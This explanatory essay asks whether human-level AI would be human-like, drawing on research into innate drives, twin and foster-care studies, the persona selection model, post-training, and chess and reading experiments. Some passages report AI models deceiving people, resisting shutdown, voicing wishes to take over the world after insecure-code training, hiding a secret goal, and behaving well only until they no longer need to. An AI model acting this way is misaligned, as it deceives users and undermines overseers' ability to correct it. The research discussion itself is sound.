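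The objection is a good reason not to treat the reward function as a complete description of a machine's motives. But it doesn't support the view that human-level AI will be human-like, because a difference in architecture could also make a machine unlike us. Someone who wanted to build an artificial person might have to get both the reward function and the architecture right.

### The case for a good upbringing

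Turing proposed educating a "child machine", and many people have since suggested that an AI would become kind if it grew up in a loving family. The AI researcher Scott Viteri defends a version of this idea. He imagines an AI with the equivalent of a human childhood, including a loving mother and other children to get along with. He argues that if such an AI was capable enough, its nurture (the training data and procedure) would matter more than its nature (transistors, gradient descent and the type of neural network).

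His most practical argument is that anyone who wants to predict what a language model will say about ancient Rome should read about ancient Rome rather than study the model's weights. He also notes that separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal features, such as detectors for curves, because those features are useful. Values are made of concepts, so he expects useful values to become common in the same way.

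Viteri even expects octopuses to have reasonably human values if they ever invent modern AI, because they would first need to build computer factories and run a worldwide economy, which they couldn't do without cooperating. But he thinks an AI could become able to destroy people well before these pressures made it wise, and that it might do so and later regret it. So his argument is about where intelligent beings end up in the long run, and it gives little reassurance about the first human-level machines.

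Byrnes's main reply is that an upbringing affects a learner only if something in the learner responds to it. A rock raised by a loving family would not change. He also imagines a robot running AlphaZero that wanders around the family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. The robot would have had the same home as the children but learned only about chess.

He also considers an AI that watches the family and learns to predict what will happen next. When the mother begins "How are", the AI might finish her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?", because that is what she usually says. It would say "I'm hungry" when it expected somebody else to say so. If its designers gave it a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal doesn't help it predict what the family will do. A child, by contrast, asks for food because she wants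 to eat. She also plays with other children because she enjoys it, not because her surroundings force her to.

Viteri answered that he had a different design in mind, in which language models would exchange messages while each learned to predict its own share of some related texts. A model that lied or wasted the others' time would lose access to information it needed, so models would benefit from being honest. He calls this the kindergarten phase. Byrnes objected that these models would have learned from vast amounts of human writing, which no child does, and that he had known sociopaths who communicated as much as anybody. Viteri's design also gives a model less reason to be honest with partners it doesn't depend on.

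Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly about what counts as nature. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, and that procedure normally determines what a system is rewarded for. Byrnes counts rewards as part of the system's nature, like a child's hunger or love of play. If Viteri's good upbringing includes a carefully chosen reward function, the two agree more than they seem to, but if it includes only a kind family, the chess-playing robot is a convincing counterexample.

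Byrnes thinks that suitable innate drives and suitable experience together might produce an AI that cares about people, and that a human family would probably provide suitable experience. But raising an AI in a family might be impractical. A machine that learned 1,000 times as fast as a person could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, but 5,000 hours of conversation with a parent would still take about 30 weeks. He suggests that it could do most of its social learning by watching sped-up videos.

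### Babies are not blank slates

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, also reject the idea. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on their website If Anyone Builds It, argues that neither babies nor AIs start out as blank slates. Some children learn to be cruel and others kind, but human brains are predisposed towards both. A child's response to love or strictness also depends on how human brains work, so an AI might respond to the same treatment quite differently.

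Their main example is the Soviet attempt to create a "New Soviet Man" who would be perfectly selfless. They say it failed because human nature is less malleable than the Soviets believed. This is weak evidence about upbringing, because people in the Soviet Union also lived with shortages and fear, and historians can't separate the effects of these from the effects of upbringing. Their point about conditional responses is stronger, and wolves illustrate it well. Some wolves raised from birth with great affection have later attacked the people who raised them.

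The blank-slate argument is compatible with Byrnes's claim that most of the brain learns from scratch. In his model, the Steering Subsystem affects what the rest of the brain learns, so two children could start with equally untrained cortices and still learn different things in the same family.

### What twins show about concern for others

If innate drives make people care about others, children who inherit different drives should differ in how much they care, even in similar homes. Psychologists have studied this through callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings, which children can have to different degrees. Children with these traits are more likely to develop psychopathy, a severe and lasting form of similar traits in adults, but many never do.

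The word "unemotional" can mislead, because a reserved child may care a great deal about others. Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, analysed parents' reports on 5,092 pairs of 16-year-old twins and found that showing little emotion was partly separate from being callous or uncaring. Trouble with social situations doesn't imply indifference to people either. O'Nions, Tick and colleagues (2015), in *Examining the Genetic and Environmental Associations between Autistic Social and Communication Deficits*, note that autistic children and children with callous-unemotional traits both have social difficulties, but that experiments suggest the difficulties differ.

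Twin studies estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genetic differences found between people. Both kinds of twins usually share a home. In the simplest version of the method, the heritability of a trait is

*h*² = 2(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If these were 0.80 and 0.45, heritability would be 0.70, meaning that genetic differences accounted for 70% of the variation in that population.

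Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used a more elaborate twin design. Mothers rated callous-unemotional traits in 8,958 pairs of twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the children's initial level of these traits, but only 43.6% of the variation in how the traits changed with age. Mothers may rate identical twins as more alike than they are, which would make these genetic estimates too high.

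Studies of adolescents and adults generally find that growing up in the same home explains little or none of the variation in psychopathic traits. Results for younger children are more mixed, and *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports that both genes and the shared environment were important. On the whole, these studies support Byrnes's view that ordinary differences in parenting have little lasting effect on personality.

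Heritability concerns only differences between people, so twin studies don't measure how much innate drives matter overall. Nearly everyone has two legs because of their genes, but most people with fewer than two lost a leg through accident or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is low. Similarly, if every child inherited the same Sympathy Reward, a twin study wouldn't detect it.

Byrnes also argues that people with weak social drives can be intelligent and competent. In support of this, researchers have generally found at most a weak relationship between psychopathic traits and intelligence test scores. But people with these traits learned their language and professions from others, most of whom had ordinary social drives. So one person can reach human-level ability without much concern for others, but that doesn't show a whole society of such people could have built schools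 or hospitals.

### The Bucharest trial

Twin studies cover mostly ordinary homes, so they provide little evidence about extreme neglect, for which Byrnes makes an exception. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, provides much better evidence. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions, at an average age of 22 months. They drew names from a hat to decide which would go to trained foster families and which would continue with the usual care. They also followed 72 children from the same city who had never lived in an institution.

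The researchers assigned children to foster families at random, so genetic differences should not favour either group. But the contrast between the groups shrank over time, because the researchers didn't interfere when children in the usual-care group left an institution, and many later lived in families. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children across the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution. Comparing the original groups therefore probably understates the harm of staying in an institution.

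The review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that when the children were 12, Humphreys and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' scores for callous-unemotional traits. Yet children in the usual-care group were 7.2 times more likely to score above the cut-off for a high level. Both results could be true if neglect affects some children severely and most hardly at all. But the trial was so small that the ratio could be very different if a few children had scored slightly higher or lower. It is therefore better evidence that foster care helps than of how much it helps.

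The overall effect was stronger in boys. Boys whose caregivers responded to their distress at 42 months tended to have lower scores at age 12. This responsiveness helped to explain why foster care worked, but caregivers' warmth did not. The researchers had not assigned children to more or less responsive caregivers within each group, so this finding is less certain than the comparison between the groups. Foster care also had benefits beyond this trait, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports less irritability at age 16.

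The review also describes a trial that gave six weeks of compassion training to teenagers in foster care, whose average age was 14.7. Their callous-unemotional scores did not differ significantly from those of teenagers on a waiting list. This doesn't contradict the Bucharest results, because a short course in adolescence is very different from years of care in early childhood.

These results show that upbringing can affect how much people care about others, at least when the alternative is severe neglect, which supports Viteri to some extent. But the children in Bucharest already had human drives, and may have been ready to respond to an adult who comforted them. A robot that only plays chess has no such drives, so foster care would have no effect on it.

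### What human cases can show about machines

Even people who care little about others belong to Bostrom's small cluster of human minds. Someone with psychopathic traits still gets hungry, feels pain and may enjoy company or praise, whereas a machine might do none of these things.

Intelligent systems can therefore vary at least as much as humans do, and possibly more. One intelligent person who grew up in a loving home and cares little about others is enough to disprove the claim that intelligence and a good upbringing always produce concern for people. But even many such people wouldn't show that most AIs would be uncaring, because developers might deliberately give AIs kinder drives than people have. Likewise, the success of foster care doesn't show that an AI would respond to affection.

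The 76.5% figure doesn't apply to machines either, because it depends on how much the children in one study differed in their genes and surroundings. If a company gave a million AIs the same reward function and sent them to different homes, the reward function would explain none of the differences between them, even if it made every one of them care only about Alice's bank balance.

An experiment on machines could separate the effects of innate drives from those of upbringing. Researchers could take one learning system, give some copies human-like social rewards and others a reward for making money, and raise half of each group among helpful people and half in isolation. They could then see whether each copy behaved more like those with the same rewards or those with the same upbringing. Researchers could run this experiment now with simple learning programs, but the result might not hold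 for a human-level learner, which would understand much more about the people around it.

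## Arguments that training on human writing makes AI human-like

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Some researchers think this normally makes them human-like, even though the models have no childhood and no innate drives like ours.

### Human concepts come first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a cautious version of the argument in a late 2025 essay, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He was answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect current training methods to produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high ratings. Carlsmith points out that a model learns very early what people mean by "honesty", "helpfulness" and "harmlessness". When developers later reward honest answers, training can build on a concept the network already has, which makes that concept more likely to shape the system's motivations.

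Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but still produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith replies that natural selection could not have made our ancestors care directly about passing on their genes, because nobody had that concept until quite recently. Developers, unlike natural selection, can try to make an AI care directly about the goal they intend.

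Knowing what honesty is doesn't make a model care about it, and Carlsmith claims only that having the concept early makes the motive more likely. He also uses "human-like motivations" narrowly, to mean goals built from concepts that people use. An AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. So this part of his argument gives a reason to expect an AI to have goals that people can understand, but not to expect it to want company or hold grudges.

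He also objects to judging how human-like a system is by its inner parts. An AI's behaviour may come from a jumble of circuits and rules of thumb, but so does a person's. He would judge the behaviour of the whole system, including in situations unlike its training. He thinks current models do fairly well by that standard, because simple training methods have produced good conduct that mostly carries over to new situations. He complains that pessimists treat failures such as "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that AI is hard to control, but don't treat the scarcity of such failures as evidence that it is easy. When models had deceived people or resisted being shut down, he wrote, they had mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task.

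Even so, Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of today's models would look very strange if anyone really understood them. He got a "fairly creepy" impression from the models' private reasoning in a study that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research conducted on scheming. He also thinks the strangeness may persist or increase in more powerful systems built the same way.

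### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, make a bolder case in *The Persona Selection Model*, which draws together ideas that several others had proposed. They start by arguing that a network can continue a story well only if it represents what each character believes and wants. In one of their examples, a base model completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job, so he writes a lukewarm reference.

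Pretraining therefore produces something like an author who can write a huge range of characters, or personas. To turn the base model into a product, developers give it a document formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Post-training then refines the assistant character, for example by making it more knowledgeable and polite. On this account, someone talking to Claude is mainly talking to this character. It makes sense to ask what the character wants, as it does with Hamlet, whether or not the model itself wants anything.

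In its simplest form, the account treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. If *x* is a request, *y* is the answer that training rewards and *c* is a possible character, then

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) · P(*c*).

P(*c*) is how probable the character was before the example, and P(*y* | *x*, *c*) is how likely that character would be to give that answer. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

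Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant has a 5% chance of being malicious. A malicious assistant puts a security hole into ordinary code half the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 1% of the time. After one insecure example, the chance that the assistant is malicious rises to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, either kind of assistant would have supplied it and the chance would have stayed at 5%.

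Experiments have produced the same pattern. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the two cases to a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. In another experiment, training on old-fashioned names for birds led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The training had not rewarded that answer, but it suits a 19th-century character.

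Marks and colleagues are confident that updating a guess about the character is an important part of what training does, but they think it goes too far to say that training does nothing else.

### Evidence from conduct and from inside the models

Some habits of AI assistants are hard to explain as things their developers wanted. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". While running a vending machine business, it told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues infer that the networks were predicting what a person in the assistant's position would say.

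Human writing also contains characters who aren't human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that answer, but it is a cliché in writing about dangerous AI. A model trained on human writing may therefore behave like a person or like a fictional AI.

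Researchers have also looked inside the networks. One method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity down into "features", many of which are active when the text involves a particular concept. Marks and colleagues collect several findings:

- Features found in a base model mostly still work after post-training. In one study, fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model.
- Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after the model had learned to misbehave. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it produced more misbehaviour, and suppressing it produced less.
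- Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a network's activity that marks how assistant-like the current character is. It already existed before post-training, when it represented helpful, professional people. When the researchers pushed the activity the other way, models seemed to forget that they were AI assistants.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* likewise describes patterns of activity that control character traits. These experiments are stronger evidence than the anecdotes, because the researchers changed something inside the network and saw its behaviour change. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from human text may be the easiest for people to recognise, so researchers may be overlooking stranger ones that post-training created.

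If this account is right, a dangerous assistant should be dangerous out of familiar motives such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than some drive that nobody can describe. The account also implies that developers should consider what each rewarded answer suggests about the character giving it. For example, training an assistant to say that it doesn't know its confidential instructions would favour a character who lies, so it would be better to train it to say that it can't reveal them. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text, and the resulting assistants behaved better or worse accordingly. Some companies already use the idea. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection used reinforcement learning to train its model to keep its identity as a helpful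 assistant, including when asked questions designed to talk it out of that identity.

The account is weaker at explaining mistakes no person would make. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once answered that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limits of the author writing the character, as when a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C writes a scientist who says so. That is reasonable for arithmetic. But if human-like conduct supports the account and every inhuman mistake is attributed to bad writing, it is hard to see what would count against it. Marks and colleagues suggest that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, could do so.

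### Imitating a drunk

In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar as an individual. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. If it did, she would start to confuse one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse, so any training that improved her predictions would keep her sober. They argue that a network that learns to predict angry people doesn't become angry, for the same reason.

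People sometimes predict someone else's anger by imagining themselves angry. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because human brains are built alike, so each of us can use our own as a model of another person's. A language model starts out nothing like the people it has to predict, so it can't predict them this way. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that its human manner is a mask over something unknown and not very human.

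This is a good reason not to infer an emotion from emotional words, or from some of the evidence found inside the models. Researchers at Anthropic found 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, such as desperation and curiosity, which influence what it writes. An actress also needs an accurate idea of desperation, and it affects how she says her lines even if she doesn't feel desperate. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that the researchers say these states function like emotions, not that Claude feels them.

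The argument is weaker for traits such as kindness or ambition, which wouldn't interfere with the actress's work as drunkenness would. Training for accurate predictions therefore wouldn't necessarily remove them. An actress who plays a drunk driver in a real car on a real road can also hit somebody while sober. Similarly, if an agent sends emails and spends money in character, the character's actions affect other people.

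Much therefore depends on whether the network has aims of its own that might lead it to drop or distort the character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about them, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads the user even though every character it plays is honest.

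The evidence on this is mixed. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format, it continued with lines of computer code, as a base model might, and revealed no secret plan. But in another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message reporting the result of a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the assistant would solve a probability problem; if tails, it would plan how to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal chances. Post-training had therefore affected text that was not in the assistant's voice. Either the assistant character's preferences had influenced what the model wrote for others, or the network had acquired preferences itself.

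### What reinforcement learning does to the human pattern

If human-like behaviour comes from pretraining, extensive later training might gradually remove it. AlphaZero learned to win board games without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a human character. Anthropic expects post-training to keep growing and worries that this growth may make AIs less like personas. Marks and colleagues say that their account didn't seem to become less accurate in 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

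Developers usually limit how far the model can move. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that training starts from the base model and keeps the new model close to it, so that its language doesn't drift. For tasks with checkable answers, *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

*J*(π) = E[*V*] − β · *D*(π, π₀).

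Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and *V* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *D* measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and β sets the penalty for differing. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of every correct response by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The formula doesn't include the style of the reasoning, but a style that reaches the right answer more often will become more common.

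For example, suppose a model reasons in ordinary prose 90% of the time and gets half of those answers right. The other 10% of the time, it uses an odd shorthand and gets 90% right. If β is 1/3, training makes each correct response about 20 times as probable, relative to the wrong ones, as it was before, and the share of shorthand rises from 10% to 16%. Removing the penalty almost completely would raise it only to about 17%. So this kind of training can make a model's reasoning stranger, but only if the strange methods work better and the model already uses them sometimes. Actual training only approximates this solution and may change the model more or less than the formula suggests.

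The same research found that a model trained on checkable answers was less convincing at acting like a kindergartener than a model without that training. On problems with right answers, models trained this way tended to be less affected by their assigned persona, which is useful when the goal is a correct answer.

The largest measurement so far comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They gave language models the transcript of each session and recorded the probability each model assigned to what the person did next. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better match. A model that gave the person's actual choice an 80% chance scores 0.22, and one that gave it a 10% chance scores 2.30.

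In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, where 0.2 is by convention a small effect.

| Comparison with the base model | Loss of fit to human responses |
|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Training to reason step by step | 0.14 |
| Training to process images | 0.07 |
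| Instruction training in Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction training in Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction training in Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction training in Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The effect is consistent but small. It has grown in successive generations of Qwen, a Chinese model family, even though the base models have become better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues found the largest losses in experiments on language and reasoning. They suggest that base models pick up human rules of thumb and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

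*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a much larger difference in games. The study compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted better nearly ten times as often as the post-trained one. The post-trained models did better in one-shot textbook games and in the first round of the longer games. People are closer to the textbook solution when they have no history with each other. After a few rounds they start to return favours and take revenge, and post-trained models are worse at predicting this.

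Both studies measure how well a model predicts people, not its behaviour or goals when it acts for itself. Their results are also compatible with the persona account. If post-training selects one patient, well-informed character, that character's answers will poorly predict those of an ordinary participant who is bored and guessing. One way to check is to ask the model to play the participant. Binz and colleagues tried something similar by telling models each person's age, nationality, education and other details, but it made almost no difference. It didn't help the base models either, so the result can't show whether post-training had damaged a model's ability to play other people.

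Post-training can also make a model more human-like if developers train it for that. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model further trained on human choices in experiments. It predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks it had not seen. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train for both more and less human-like answers, with a language model judging how human-like each answer was. Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. That may be true of the assistant's general character, but developers are already making models slightly less human-like in some respects without trying to.

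### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

Carlsmith also argues that an AI with strange motives could still be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that the future such an AI would most want would be worthless to us, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would bring it about. Carlsmith accepts this for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can and that nobody can correct. But he says even an AI with perfect values would take over the world in that position, and then use its power well. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown, and he thinks their motives need not be exactly right.

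He compares this with software that recognises cats. The software evidently doesn't see cats as we do, because it can misread altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but it still labels most new photographs correctly. Similarly, one AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where it could do serious harm. People also differ slightly in their ideas of honesty, and we don't usually conclude that one of them must be untrustworthy.

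Carlsmith's other reason is his view that an honest person usually rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds. She doesn't search for the most honest action in the world. Such a search would put more strain on her concept of honesty, because it would exploit any flaw in the concept. In the same way, finding the most cat-like image possible puts more strain on the concept of a cat than deciding whether a photograph shows one.

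An AI with an ambitious task may still search for ways around its own rules. An AI that must make as much money as possible over ten years but won't lie may find a way to mislead investors without saying anything false. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, but points out that it would also arise for an AI with an entirely human idea of honesty. Strange concepts make the problem harder because people can't easily foresee the gaps in the AI's rules.

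The strongest reply is that good behaviour in familiar situations may reveal little about behaviour in unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligent AI would meet them constantly because it would have many more options. Our ancestors' tastes suited the food they could find, and nobody could easily have predicted ice cream from those tastes. Likewise, honesty and schmonesty might call for the same choices in everything an AI can do now, but different choices about something it invents later. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* similarly argues that a human-like persona wouldn't grow into a superintelligence the way a human would, so it would end up with different values.

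Carlsmith answers that developers may not have to take such a large step at once. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at its new level, and then give it more freedom without also modifying it. He admits that the standard of reliability would have to be far higher than for recognising cats, and that people should try extremely hard not to depend on AIs with motives they don't understand. The plan also works only if the tests show how the AI would really behave, and an AI with strange long-term goals might, like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, behave well only until it no longer needed to.

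## Experiments that give machines and people the same tasks

Researchers can test how human-like a machine is by giving it a task that people have already done and comparing individual answers, including the wrong ones. Similar total scores show that the machine performs about as well as people, but not that it responds like them, because two students can both get 70% in an exam by answering different questions correctly.

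Researchers have compared machines and people in chess, reading, a game about money, a wide range of psychology experiments, and conversation. The results are evidence about whether machines become more or less like people as they get better at a task, and whether they resemble people by default or only when someone trains or asks them to.

### Chess: as strong as an amateur, or like one

The best chess programs are far stronger than any person, so chess sites offer weaker versions that amateurs can beat. The sites usually weaken a program by limiting how far ahead it searches. A weakened program may win about as often as an amateur, but it might do so with moves no amateur would choose.

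McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested this on games from the chess site Lichess, where the average player's rating is about 1500. They sorted the games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and took 10,000 games (about 500,000 positions) from each group. They left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. For every other position, they compared the program's choice with the move the person made.

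The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a traditional chess program, each with a different limit on its search. They also tested eight versions of Leela, which learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. These versions came from different points in Leela's training, so some were much weaker than others.

The researchers then built a third program, Maia, with the same kind of neural network as Leela. They trained it on human games to predict the move a person would make instead of finding the best one. They made nine versions, one for each rating group, and trained each on 12 million games. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength by playing that many games against itself.

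| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, very weak version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strong version | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, from players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
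| Maia, from players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, from players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Limiting Stockfish's search made it weaker but did not make it play like a weak human player. Every version matched the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100. The strongest version was the best at predicting a weak player's next move, even though it plays far better than that player.

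Leela became more like people as it got stronger, presumably because amateurs are also trying to win and often find a good move. But its highest score only matched Maia's lowest, which came from using the Maia for 1900-rated players to predict the moves of 1100-rated ones. Each version of Maia did best on players near its own level. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, moves that reduce a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

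So a program can play at an amateur's level without playing like an amateur. The versions of Maia agreed with one another on at least 65% of moves, while Stockfish at depth 15 agreed with them on only 42% to 46%. If Maia is a fair model of the players, weak and strong amateurs play more like each other than like Stockfish.

No program could match every move, because people choose different moves in the same position. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so it is hard to say how close 53% is to a perfect imitation. Searching ahead is essential to Leela's strength, but it lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

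### Maia's successors

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a different set of 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for its successor, Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026), a study of individual playing styles, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

Larger versions of Maia-3 predict people's moves better. The version with 5 million weights matched 55.4% of moves, the one with 23 million matched 56.6% and the one with 79 million matched 57.1%. The more capable networks were more human-like because their task was to predict people. When Leela's developers used the same design for a network that plays to win, Leela gained more than 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Depending on its training, the same design can play at a superhuman level or much like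 a human amateur.

GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7% of the players' moves, more than Maia-2. The comparison favours GPT-3.5 because its input included the earlier moves of each game, while Maia-2's input was only the current position. Nobody designed GPT-3.5 to imitate chess players, so some likeness to people can come from pretraining alone.

Researchers can also train a model to imitate a particular player. *Matilda* reports that training Maia further on one person's games raises its accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points, but takes at least 5,000 games. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games.

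A model can imitate people well overall and still lack a particular human habit. People tend to prefer advancing their chess pieces to retreating them, perhaps because of where they sit at the board. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of chess teams, checked Maia for this and other known biases. It found most of them in Maia's play, but Maia did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela did.

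### Making a beginner's mistakes with an expert's knowledge

Maia-2 is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, so it can play like a beginner or an expert without changing its weights. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside the network when the rating changes. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one.

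They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts from the network's internal activity, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting. At the low settings, the network apparently still represented the threat but chose the move a beginner would make.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. They taught it the best moves and tested it on positions it had not seen. At the lowest setting, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This shows that the rest of the network still held most of the information needed to play well. It doesn't show that Maia-2 was close to playing well, because the retraining supplied new guidance about which moves to choose.

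A human beginner may blunder because she never notices the threat. If so, Maia-2 makes the same mistake for a different reason, and its behaviour is more human-like than its process. But beginners also overlook threats they would recognise if someone pointed them out, and nobody has probed human brains for the 172 chess concepts tested in Maia-2. When a system is playing a weak character, its mistakes are a poor guide to what it can do.

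### Better at predicting words, worse at predicting readers

People tend to spend longer on words they didn't expect. A language model assigns a probability to every word, so researchers can use it to estimate how unexpected each word is. The usual measure is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it).

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Researchers then test how well surprisal explains the time people spent on each word of a text.

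In early studies, more powerful models explained reading times better, according to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026). The trend later reversed. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Models that predicted the text better were worse at explaining how long people took to read it.

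The larger models' predictions were wrong particularly often for names, which people read more slowly than predicted. For example, a sentence might mention the American president who was shot in 1881. A large model trained on many texts about him might give "Garfield" a probability of 1/2, while a typical reader would give it 1/200. The surprisal would be 1 bit for the model and about 7.6 bits for the reader, so the model's surprisal would underestimate how much the name slows the reader down. Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise sequences of words from their training text.

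The amount of training seems to matter most. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, compared models at different points in their training and found that most predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens. That is roughly 1.5 billion words, or 15 times the usual estimate of what a child hears by age 12. Llama 3.1 was trained on 7,500 times as many tokens.

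Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give three reasons for the decline: current models have been trained on far more text than any person has read, they remember more of it, and they keep better track of what they have just read. Oh and Linzen therefore recommend building models with more human-like memories.

An n-gram model, an older technique, estimates the probability of a word from only the few words before it, using counts of how often they have occurred together. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* reports that models that behave like n-gram models fit reading times best. It also notes that word frequency explains much of the apparent effect of surprisal, and often improves predictions even when added to a language model's surprisal.

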